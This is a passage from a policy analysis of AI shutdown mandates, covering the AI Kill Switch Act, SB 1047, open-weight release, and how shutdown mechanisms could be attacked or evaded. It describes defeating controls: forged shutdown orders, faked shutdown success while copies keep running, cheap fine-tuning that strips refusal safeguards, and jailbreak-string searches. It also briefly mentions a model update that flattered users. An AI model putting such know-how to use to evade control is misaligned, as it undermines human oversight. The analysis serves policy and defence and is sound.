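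This problem is easy to reduce. The department and each company could exchange contacts and digital signing keys in advance, and staff could call a known number before acting. A check like that takes minutes. The bill includes no procedure for authenticating an order, although the department could create one.

Automatic shutdown, which OpenAI is developing, has a different weakness. An attacker with an ordinary account could make the software stop a model by imitating the behaviour it is designed to detect. False alarms would also be a problem. If a monitor reviewed 100 million sessions a day and wrongly raised a severe alarm in one of every ten million, it would raise ten false alarms a day. Ending those ten sessions would annoy ten customers, but stopping the whole model each time would make it unusable. A sensible rule would let software stop a session or account but require a person's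 approval to stop a whole model.

The monitor may also have flaws. According to Axios, evaluators at METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which the company has patched.

The damage from a false shutdown would depend on what customers had prepared. The June withdrawal caused no widely reported failure of essential services, but Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Organisations that used Mythos for cyber defence lost access to it, and an attacker might want to switch off that kind of model before starting an attack.

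Stopping an agent may be unsafe. An agent that stops halfway through adding chlorine to a town's water could leave a valve open. Utilities need a backup for sudden stops even without a shutdown power, because a hosted model can fail for many ordinary reasons, but the bill does not require them to prepare one.

### The 2017 attack on a plant's shutdown system

Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, points out in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that manufacturing plants, subways, power grids and even jet skis have kill switches. But at least one plant's emergency shutdown system has been the target of a serious cyberattack.

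In 2017, hackers used malware later named Triton to attack the controllers of the emergency shutdown system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They reached the controllers through the plant's computer network and could reprogram them partly because staff had left a physical key switch in the position that allowed it. In August, the controllers' processors detected a mismatch in their code and shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt. The security company FireEye concluded that the hackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

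The Triton attack supports the claim that attackers will target a shutdown system. It also suggests that false shutdowns, which critics concentrate on, are less dangerous than a shutdown system that has been secretly disabled. The false shutdown interrupted the plant's production, but it also exposed the attack. If the hackers had disabled the controllers without being noticed, the plant might have exploded or released toxic gas in an emergency. A developer's shutdown mechanism could fail in the same way if an intruder changed it to report success while copies of the model kept running. Regular tests with an independent check of the servers would be the best protection against this.

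After Triton, plant owners kept their safety systems because running without them would be more dangerous. They could make the systems harder to attack, for example by turning the key and separating the controllers from other networks. The same reasoning applies to AI only if a shutdown mechanism would stop a dangerous model.

### Nvidia's case against switches in chips

The security objection is strongest when the switch is in the hardware. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He rejects the comparison with remotely erasing a lost phone because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. Lieu used the phone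 comparison a year later.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the post followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in the company's chips. Nvidia had earned about $17 billion from China in its previous financial year, and Chinese customers would be reluctant to buy chips that the US government could turn off.

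Reber's engineering argument is still sound. A flaw in a chip can last as long as the chip, and one design may run in thousands of data centres. If chips needed regular licences to keep working, an attacker who disabled the licensing service could eventually stop them all, and one who stole the service's signing key could keep forbidden chips running. Researchers who proposed such licences in 2024 also warned of risks, according to a press report carried by Slashdot. Reber is less persuasive on Clipper. He presents it as a case where flaws let malicious parties tamper with the software, but Blaze's attack used the chip's standard interface and didn't tamper with anything.

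Advocates of chip security mostly reply that they do not want a kill switch either. The Chip Security Act, a separate bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips stay in authorized locations. The CyberScoop article says the bill mandates a kill switch in chips, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says it explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors, and that companies could use periodic on-site audits instead of any particular technology. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also finds that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and excludes consumer hardware.

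That reply answers the charge about a mandate but leaves two concerns. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether chips need further controls, possibly including a kill switch. It also warns that a flaw in the location check could reveal where the US government and its allies keep their most sensitive chips. However, the assessment would not itself require a kill switch, and a location check alone cannot stop a chip. Nvidia and the fund agree about switches in hardware.

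### The design that the AI Kill Switch Act requires

A shutdown procedure inside a company, a remote trigger held by the government and a switch built into chips carry very different risks.

| Design | What an attacker would need | How far a false shutdown could reach | How to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure inside the company | Staff credentials or a convincing forged order | One developer's models | Restart the model and replace the credentials |
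| Remote government trigger | Access to the government's system | Every developer connected to it | Disconnect the trigger, then restart each model |
| Switch built into chips | The signing key, control of the licensing service or a flaw in the design | Every chip that uses the system, whoever owns it | Update the chips if possible, or replace them |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, requires only a shutdown procedure inside the company. It does not give the government a key or a remote trigger, or require a switch in chips. The Secretary would write the detailed rules and might try to demand a direct connection, but a company could object that the bill lets the Secretary order a company to act but not to act in its place. A connection that only lets data out of the company would let officials verify a shutdown without giving them, or anyone who hacked them, a way to send commands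 in.

A government trigger would be much riskier because one mistake could affect many companies. In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

The bill's main security weakness is that it does not require companies to protect the shutdown mechanism. The department's compulsory rules would be due within 90 days of enactment, but its voluntary standards for shutting down models would not be due until 180 days, so companies might build their mechanisms before they had any official guidance. The 1994 wiretap law is stricter because it requires "the affirmative intervention" of one of the phone company's own employees for a wiretap on its premises. Congress could copy that rule and also require two people to approve any shutdown of a whole model.

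Suppose a company authorizes three managers, each with a 1% chance of believing a forged order and a 10% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency. If any one of them can stop the model, a forgery sent to all three succeeds about 3% of the time. If two must agree, it succeeds about 0.03% of the time, and the company fails to act on a real order about 2.8% of the time. Both rates are lower than with a single manager. The calculation assumes that the managers fail independently, which is optimistic because a good forgery might fool all three.

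The department would also need to protect what it learned from companies' incident reports and its own inspections, which could include details of how each company's shutdown mechanism works. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system that held chemical plants' security plans at CISA, the agency that would administer the AI Kill Switch Act. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data. It could limit the harm from another breach by inspecting the most sensitive details at the companies' offices and not keeping copies.

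## Whether released model weights can be shut down

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it had never published the weights. A company that has published a model's weights can delete the files it put online and close its own service, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

### Why release is close to irreversible

Anyone with a copy of the weights has the complete model and can run it with free software on a machine without an internet connection, so the developer has no opportunity to refuse. They can also alter the copy and share the altered version. Even the largest models are quick to copy. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) is about 500 gigabytes when compressed, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over an hour to send over a one-gigabit connection.

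*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights that August, and people download the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to suspend the release of any model in its "red zone" of unacceptable risk. If a model is found to be in the red zone after release, the framework can recommend only "ecosystem-level responses", which presumably means asking download sites and hosting companies for help.

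The most downloaded family of open-weight models is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face had recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 by its August report, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Qwen's total passed three billion when other platforms were included. New models spread fast too. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 4 September, had 410,100 downloads within a month, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

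Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies of a model exist. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated software tests can inflate the total. A company that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand servers is counted only once. The exact number hardly matters for a shutdown, because anyone with one surviving copy can make more.

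People also build new models from the ones they download by training them further, compressing them or merging them with others. Hugging Face counted 151,448 of these derivatives for Qwen in August, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day, according to Constellation Research. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the platform's autumn survey, reports more than 170,000 by the end of November. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives Alibaba's own figure of over 300,000. Many derivatives are only repackaged copies, but a dangerous ability in the original could survive in any of them, and an official who reviewed 100 a day could not keep up with the new ones.

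Open-weight models are also close to the best closed models on some tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that they trail the best closed models by six months to a year. Hugging Face's autumn survey puts the lag at two to five months on some benchmarks, though the two estimates use different measures. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, the month Fable came back online. 凤凰网 reports that Kimi K3 solved 69% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, and Fable 5 solved 70%. So within two months of the June 2026 order, people could download a model about as good as Fable at one kind of programming. That does not mean it is as good at hacking, and open-weight models are still far behind in other fields. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6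 Astra scored 63%.

### Models that companies tried to withdraw

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, which removed some of the copies and links. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team had built its own chatbot on it. In July, Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

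Withdrawal also failed after a deliberate release in April 2024, although the leak is sometimes dismissed as merely a failure of secrecy. Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a compulsory test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded and reposted the model, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, which concluded that it "effectively can never be removed from the internet". At least one company, OctoAI, was already selling access. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how the company had put the largest version on its service almost as Microsoft was taking it down.

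Microsoft had less legal power over those copies than Meta had over LLaMA. Meta's licence limited LLaMA to research, so Meta could at least send copyright notices. Microsoft's WizardLM team released two of the three versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable and lets anyone redistribute the software, so Microsoft had already allowed people to repost them.

Microsoft had the same experience in 2025 with VibeVoice, a model that generates speech. It disabled the project's page in September, a few weeks after the release, because people were using the model in ways it had not intended, but users had already copied the weights. That autumn, Google withdrew Gemma only from AI Studio, a website where people can try out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had fabricated a criminal allegation about her. Google said casual visitors were misusing a developer's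 tool. Cutting them off was a reasonable aim, but developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and the weights stayed online for download.

Download sites can also remove models, though usually only one copy at a time. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

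Some people are preparing for more removals. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open-weight models through torrent links that it says "can never be taken down". People who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so there is no central server to close. The claim is exaggerated, because a torrent stops working when the last person stops sharing it, but popular models are unlikely to run out of sharers.

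Withdrawing a model can still slow its spread, though it does not stop anyone who already has the weights. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of model pages account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese article on the platform's summer survey. Deleting a well-known page therefore removes the easiest way for most people to get the model. Even a few days' delay could help if software companies needed the time to fix flaws that the model was good at finding.

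### The hardware a copy needs

Officials are more likely to stop a copy of a large model from running than to find it. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, a compressed format that somewhat reduces its accuracy. A standard AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so the model fits on one server with 140 gigabytes left for the text it is working on. At sixteen bits per parameter, it would need 2,000 gigabytes and four of these servers.

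| Parameters | Weights at four bits each | Hardware that can run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | A phone |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion (Qwen3.8-27B) | 13.5 GB | One gaming graphics card |
| 120 billion (gpt-oss-120b) | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
| 2.78 trillion (largest Chinese release, January to July 2026) | 1,390 GB | Three such servers |

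Few people own an eight-chip server, so most users of a trillion-parameter model rent one or pay a company that already hosts the model. At $2 an hour per chip, renting a server costs about $11,500 a month. If the main cloud and hosting companies all refused to run a particular model, most of its users would lose access to it. Running thousands of agents at once would also require many servers, which are harder to hide than one.

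Cloud companies could not shut down a model that someone runs on their own server. A new server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which a university, a medium-sized company or a successful criminal gang could afford, and a foreign government could buy thousands. Cloud companies would also struggle to recognize the model on a rented server, because a customer who rents a whole server normally installs their own files, and busy chips look much the same whatever they are running. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether one model descends from another, but a cloud company would need access to the customer's model to use them.

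Small models don't need a cloud company. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a laptop, and no government could inspect every laptop. Most downloads are of small models. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters make up 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion only about 1%. Lambert and Brand, who track only about 1,500 mainstream language models, find that those under 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads.

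The models most likely to prompt an emergency order are therefore the least copied and the hardest to run. This helps officials for now, but the advantage will shrink as developers fit more ability into smaller models. A future model that runs on a gaming computer could be as capable as one that needs a rented server today.

### Weights that need permission to run

A developer could try to keep an off switch by publishing weights that don't work without its cooperation. Casper and colleagues review three ways to do this.

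Hardware locking ties a model to particular chips. A secure component checks that the chip has approval to run the model, and a developer could in principle withhold that approval later. All users would need specialized hardware, which smaller developers and their customers may not be able to afford. Casper and colleagues expect the method to be useful in niche applications at best.

In a split deployment, users download most of the model while the developer keeps some of its layers on a server. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, or word fragment, that the model produces. If the developer switches off its server, every user's copy stops working. This exchange slows the model, and researchers do not yet know how much of a large model the developer must hold back to prevent users from reconstructing the missing layers.

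The developer could also publish encrypted weights and keep for itself the ability to encrypt questions for the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run the model without decrypting anything. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, so a trillion-parameter model is tens of thousands of times too big.

These designs preserve an off switch, but users lose the main attraction of open weights, which is being able to run the whole model themselves. Casper and colleagues do not count such designs as open-weight releases in the usual sense. They suggest using them for a trial stage, when a developer could watch for problems and still change its mind. That seems the most realistic use, but the developer loses the off switch once it publishes the full weights.

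### Training that resists modification

Other researchers accept that copies will spread and try to make them safer. Nobody could switch off a model protected this way, but it might be less dangerous if someone tried to misuse it.

Developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can continue the training and weaken those refusals, so researchers have looked for safeguards that survive it. They often measure durability in fine-tuning steps, each one a small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training, and "unlearning" methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge, have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. Papers proposing special defences often report that the defences last for thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred.

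One probable reason for the gap is that inventors prepare their defences for a narrow range of modifications, while outsiders try others. *TamperBench* (2026) applied a common test, with nine kinds of tampering, to 21 open-weight models, including plain models, models trained to follow instructions and models with extra defences. The results can therefore be compared directly. This matters to a developer deciding whether to publish, because an inventor's own estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

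Withstanding several hundred steps of fine-tuning is very little protection, because even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against deliberate harmful fine-tuning before release.

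### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most durable results so far come from models that never learned the dangerous material. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, lasting more than ten times as long as defences that developers add after the main training. This is strong evidence for the method at the scale tested, but the models were less than a hundredth the size of the largest open-weight releases. Bigger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more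 from each example. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering training data has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which one version was ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for general habits such as producing toxic language. It also limits only the knowledge a model retains from training, not the information it can use from a document it is given.

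Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter out of training data. A model learns to find and fix software flaws from much of the same material, so removing all of it would make the model a much worse programming assistant. Filtering may therefore do little about the hacking ability that worried officials in the June 2026 order, even if it makes biological weapons knowledge scarce in open-weight models.

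### Models spread across many machines

A group can train a model without owning a data centre. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 data-centre chips spread over three continents. Each site trained its own copy for 100 steps before the sites combined their changes, so they needed to communicate only occasionally. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion parameters, and people could join its training without approval.

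These projects were still small. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, by a common rule of thumb. Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

The volunteers were also easier to find than home-computer users would be, because most of them contributed servers with eight data-centre chips. Officials could look for them through the data centres and cloud companies that housed the servers. They could also approach whoever maintained the training software or stored the latest version of the model. Covenant-72B coordinated its participants through a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together, which leaves officials fewer central points to act on. An order during training could still slow or stop such a project, but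 once the weights are published, they are as hard to recall as any others.

People can also run a model together. Petals, a research project that began in 2022, gives each volunteer's machine a few of the model's layers and passes every request from one machine to the next. If a machine drops out, the software finds another that holds the same layers, so disconnecting one volunteer does not stop the model. At four bits per parameter, about two dozen gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each could hold a trillion-parameter model.

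A network of home computers would run a large model slowly. The Petals team ran a model of 176 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second, so a 1,000-word answer would take more than 20 minutes. Newer models and better connections can increase that speed, but such a network is still a poor way to run hundreds of fast-moving agents. For now, it is more useful for keeping a model available after cloud companies have dropped it.

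### How a court treated software that nobody can switch off

The nearest American precedent is Tornado Cash, a set of programs called smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their ability to change or remove many of these programs. In 2022 the Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash under IEEPA, the main US sanctions law, saying that North Korean hackers and others had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued over the sanctions.

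IEEPA allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The trial judge gave the Treasury's broad definition of that word "heightened deference" and ruled for the department, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. The Fifth Circuit reversed in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). It held that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody, including the creators, can own or control a program that no one can change or remove, as 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) explains. Nobody could exclude others from using the programs either. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the judges accepted that criminals may take advantage of Tornado Cash but thought that closing the gap was up to Congress.

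The decision distinguishes contracts that their operators can update or disconnect from contracts that nobody can alter. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) describes this distinction as critical for developers. A hosted model resembles the first kind, since its operator can switch it off, while published weights resemble the second in that the developer can no longer stop people from using them.

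Released weights only partly resemble the Tornado Cash contracts, and the differences mostly help the government. The contracts run on a network that no one person controls, whereas a copy of a model does nothing until somebody runs it on a particular machine. That person owns the machine, can keep others off it and can obey an order to stop. A developer may also hold copyright in the weights, although whether copyright covers them is unsettled. A court could therefore treat each copy as property even if nobody controls all of them.

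*Van Loon* also concerns only the meaning of "property" in one law. The export-control powers behind the June order do not depend on whether a model is property, and Congress could write a shutdown law without using the word. The case would mainly give a developer a persuasive argument that it should not be punished for failing to stop copies it cannot reach.

The sanctions had some effect while they lasted. GitHub took down the project's code, its main website went offline, and fewer people used the service, but the contracts kept running and no one could switch them off. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In the same way, prosecuting an AI developer might discourage the next release, but it would not stop the copies already on other people's machines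 from working.

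## Whether mandates would end the open release of models

Some defenders of open-weight models argue that a shutdown mandate would in effect ban publishing weights, even if it never mentioned publication. A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy, they could comply only by keeping the weights private.

This argument is sound if the law covers other people's copies. Whether it does depends on a few words in the definition of a shutdown, and California's legislators changed those words three times between April and August 2024.

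### What "full shutdown" meant in SB 1047

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to be able to stop a large model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill defined a person as almost anyone outside government. Read literally, this requirement covered even a copy on a stranger's laptop.

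The drafters surely meant the developer's own computers, but the phrase "a person" in the earlier versions does not mean "the developer". A company about to publish a model would have had to hope that a court would treat the two terms as the same. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) therefore overstates the case when it describes those versions as unambiguously limited to models that the developer controlled.

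On 5 June, the California Legislature limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It also excluded models offered under a licence that anyone can get without negotiation. This exclusion covered open-source licences, but it arguably also covered the standard terms for subscribing to a hosted chatbot, so it might have removed much of the duty's purpose.

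Legislators rewrote the definition of a full shutdown again two weeks later. It would now cover "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). An unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

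But the words "a covered model" had no such limit. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the duty therefore applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not". This reading was reasonable but probably wrong, since a downloaded model is a copy and copies counted only if the developer controlled them. A developer that guessed wrong about a model trained with $100 million of computing could have owed a $10 million penalty.

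The version that the California Legislature passed in late August limits the shutdown duty to "a covered model controlled by a developer" and derivatives that a developer controls, so the duty could no longer ban open release.

| Version of SB 1047 | What the developer had to be able to stop | A downloaded copy on a stranger's computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 April 2024 | All copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Covered, if read literally |
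| 5 June | Copies and derivatives held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under standard licences | Not covered |
| Late June | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Probably not covered |
| As passed, late August | Models and derivatives the developer controls | Not covered |

### What the critics of 2024 objected to

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the best-known attack on the shutdown duty while the June wording was still in place. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) wrote that a kill switch "will devastate the open-source community". She feared that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete, but did not argue that developers would be unable to comply.

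Li's fear had a slight basis in the text, because the attorney general could have asked a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights before the August amendments. But the order would have bound only whoever had violated the act, so it would not have erased a student's copy. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the bill, the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's control. Brookings considers it ambiguous whether Li misrepresented the bill. The August amendments dealt with both problems by limiting the shutdown duty and removing shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

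Groups that work on open software mostly objected to parts of the bill other than the shutdown duty. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, sent Wiener a joint letter with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI that did not mention the duty. They complained that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" about what strangers might do with a model, and pointed out that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to prevent ransom notes. Mozilla's remaining worry after the bill passed, given in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), was that officials would control the computing thresholds without any duty to raise them as larger models proved safe.

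The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), a digital-rights group, took a "support if amended" position on the bill in March. Its concern about shutdown was with cloud companies, which would have needed a way to stop a customer's model. It thought the unclear rules on who could demand this invited "troublesome government control" over lawful uses. That is a fair point about open weights, because most people who use a very large model have to run it on rented servers.

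Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, accused Wiener of placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that critics expected liability to discourage companies such as Meta from releasing models.

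Liability was a more serious threat to open release than the shutdown duty. Under the final bill, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer also had to take reasonable care over altered copies, including those it did not control. Someone else became the responsible developer only if they spent at least $10 million on computing to modify the model. Brookings cites evidence that the safeguards on leading open models could be stripped in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that published weights would therefore have remained responsible for almost every altered copy.

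*Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, published by the R Street Institute, exaggerated when it called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. The bill covered harm only if the model contributed materially to it, and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Brookings points out that ordinary negligence law may already impose a similar standard. But a jury could have decided that publishing a model with dangerous abilities was careless, so a cautious company might have kept such a model private.

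Many of the critics had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, some of them open-source developers. According to Lovely's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Li had founded a billion-dollar AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited her essay mentioned it. Meta and IBM had launched the AI Alliance, which asked for a veto. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* lists Ion Stoica of Berkeley among the academic opponents, and he co-founded Databricks, which publishes open models. EFF had no product to protect, and its objections were the most moderate. Scientists as eminent as the critics supported the bill, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This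 AI Bill* (2024) reports.

Newsom objected that the bill regulated large models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, according to his office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). He did not give open source as his reason for the veto. He announced the same day that Li would help the state develop guardrails.

### A university, a large company and a foreign developer

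Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act have concentrated on security and political abuse, probably because Lieu has said that it would not affect open-weight models. However, the bill before the U.S. House lacks the phrase that settled the dispute in California. It requires a covered company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", and does not limit this to copies the company controls. How much the omission matters depends on the developer.

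Suppose a university trains a model with more than $100 million of computing and posts the weights online for free. It offers no hosted service and earns nothing, so it is not a covered entity. A separate exemption protects anyone who offers a model for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only", and the Secretary of Homeland Security cannot remove it by rule. But because of the word "only", the university might not qualify for this exemption if it used the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. That makes no difference under the present definitions, but it would if the Secretary dropped the revenue floor and extended the definitions to downloads.

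A large company that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights has a more immediate problem. Suppose it earns $600 million a year from access, and people have downloaded the weights onto 20,000 machines. If the Secretary applied the duty literally to those machines, the company would be in permanent violation and face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, which is more than the model earns. For this company, the critics would be right that a shutdown duty is a ban on release.

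A court would probably reject the literal reading. Judges avoid reading a law to require the impossible, and the bill's references to accounts and user access suggest that Congress had a hosted service in mind. But the company might stop publishing the models it sells rather than risk a court adopting the literal reading. It could also publish one model and sell another, as long as regulators treated them as separate technologies. Congress could remove the problem by copying California's phrase, "controlled by a developer".

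If a Chinese company published a model and sold access to it worldwide, the bill could cover the hosted service. It does not require a covered entity to be American or to earn its revenue in the United States, and it lets the Secretary investigate abroad where the law allows. But the government would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. If Congress extended the duty to published weights, American developers would have to stop releasing them while Chinese developers continued, and Americans could still download popular Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. Blocking foreign models would take a separate law. US officials and AI companies were already debating restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in August, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

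The bill's treatment of all three developers could change, because the Secretary must update the definitions every year and consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". That factor could justify either a clearer exemption for open weights or a rule that covers them, creating the ban that critics fear. A company could challenge such a rule by arguing that the power to update a definition does not allow the Secretary to discard its main elements.

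Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem" but did not rule out making them "part of the alert system" later. If he meant a duty to report incidents, a publisher could comply without controlling the copy that caused the incident.

### What open release provides

Defenders of open release most often cite its benefits for scrutiny, research, privacy and independence from a single supplier. The evidence is better for some of these benefits than for others.

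Mozilla and its co-signatories argue that outsiders can test an open model's abilities and risks more easily than a closed model's, and there is good evidence for this. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, an open chatbot, to search for strings of text that defeat safety training. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, so access to one model's weights exposed a weakness in others. Attackers can also use open weights to run the same search.

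Of the benefits of open release, research has the most evidence behind it. The TamperBench comparison of 21 models, for example, would have been impossible if the researchers could only send prompts to a developer's server. Scientists who study a model's internal workings also need its weights. But much of this research uses models that are small or well behind the frontier, so it is a weaker argument for releasing the most capable ones. Developers could let vetted researchers study those models on company servers, although students and critics of the company might not be given access.

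Open models can protect privacy because users can run them on their own machines. A hospital, for example, can use one without sending patient records to anyone. This benefit is smaller for the largest models, since most users would run them on a cloud company's servers.

The June 2026 order showed that a company can lose a hosted model overnight, whereas nobody could have withdrawn a copy running on the company's own hardware. This independence conflicts with the purpose of a shutdown mandate, because the copy would keep working whether the order was mistaken or justified.

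Defenders of open release also cite its popularity. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* cites more than a million downloads of Meta's Llama 3 and over 600 models derived from it. These figures show that people wanted the model, but give little evidence about whether they would have been worse off with a hosted one.

### The loophole objection

Other critics think that legislators gave open-weight models too much protection. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, acknowledged that the June 2024 amendments excused developers from shutting down copies they did not control, but complained that this undermined the purpose of the bill. If a model needs an off switch because it could be dangerous, publishing it makes the danger harder to deal with, yet the publisher has fewer duties than a company that keeps the model on its own servers.

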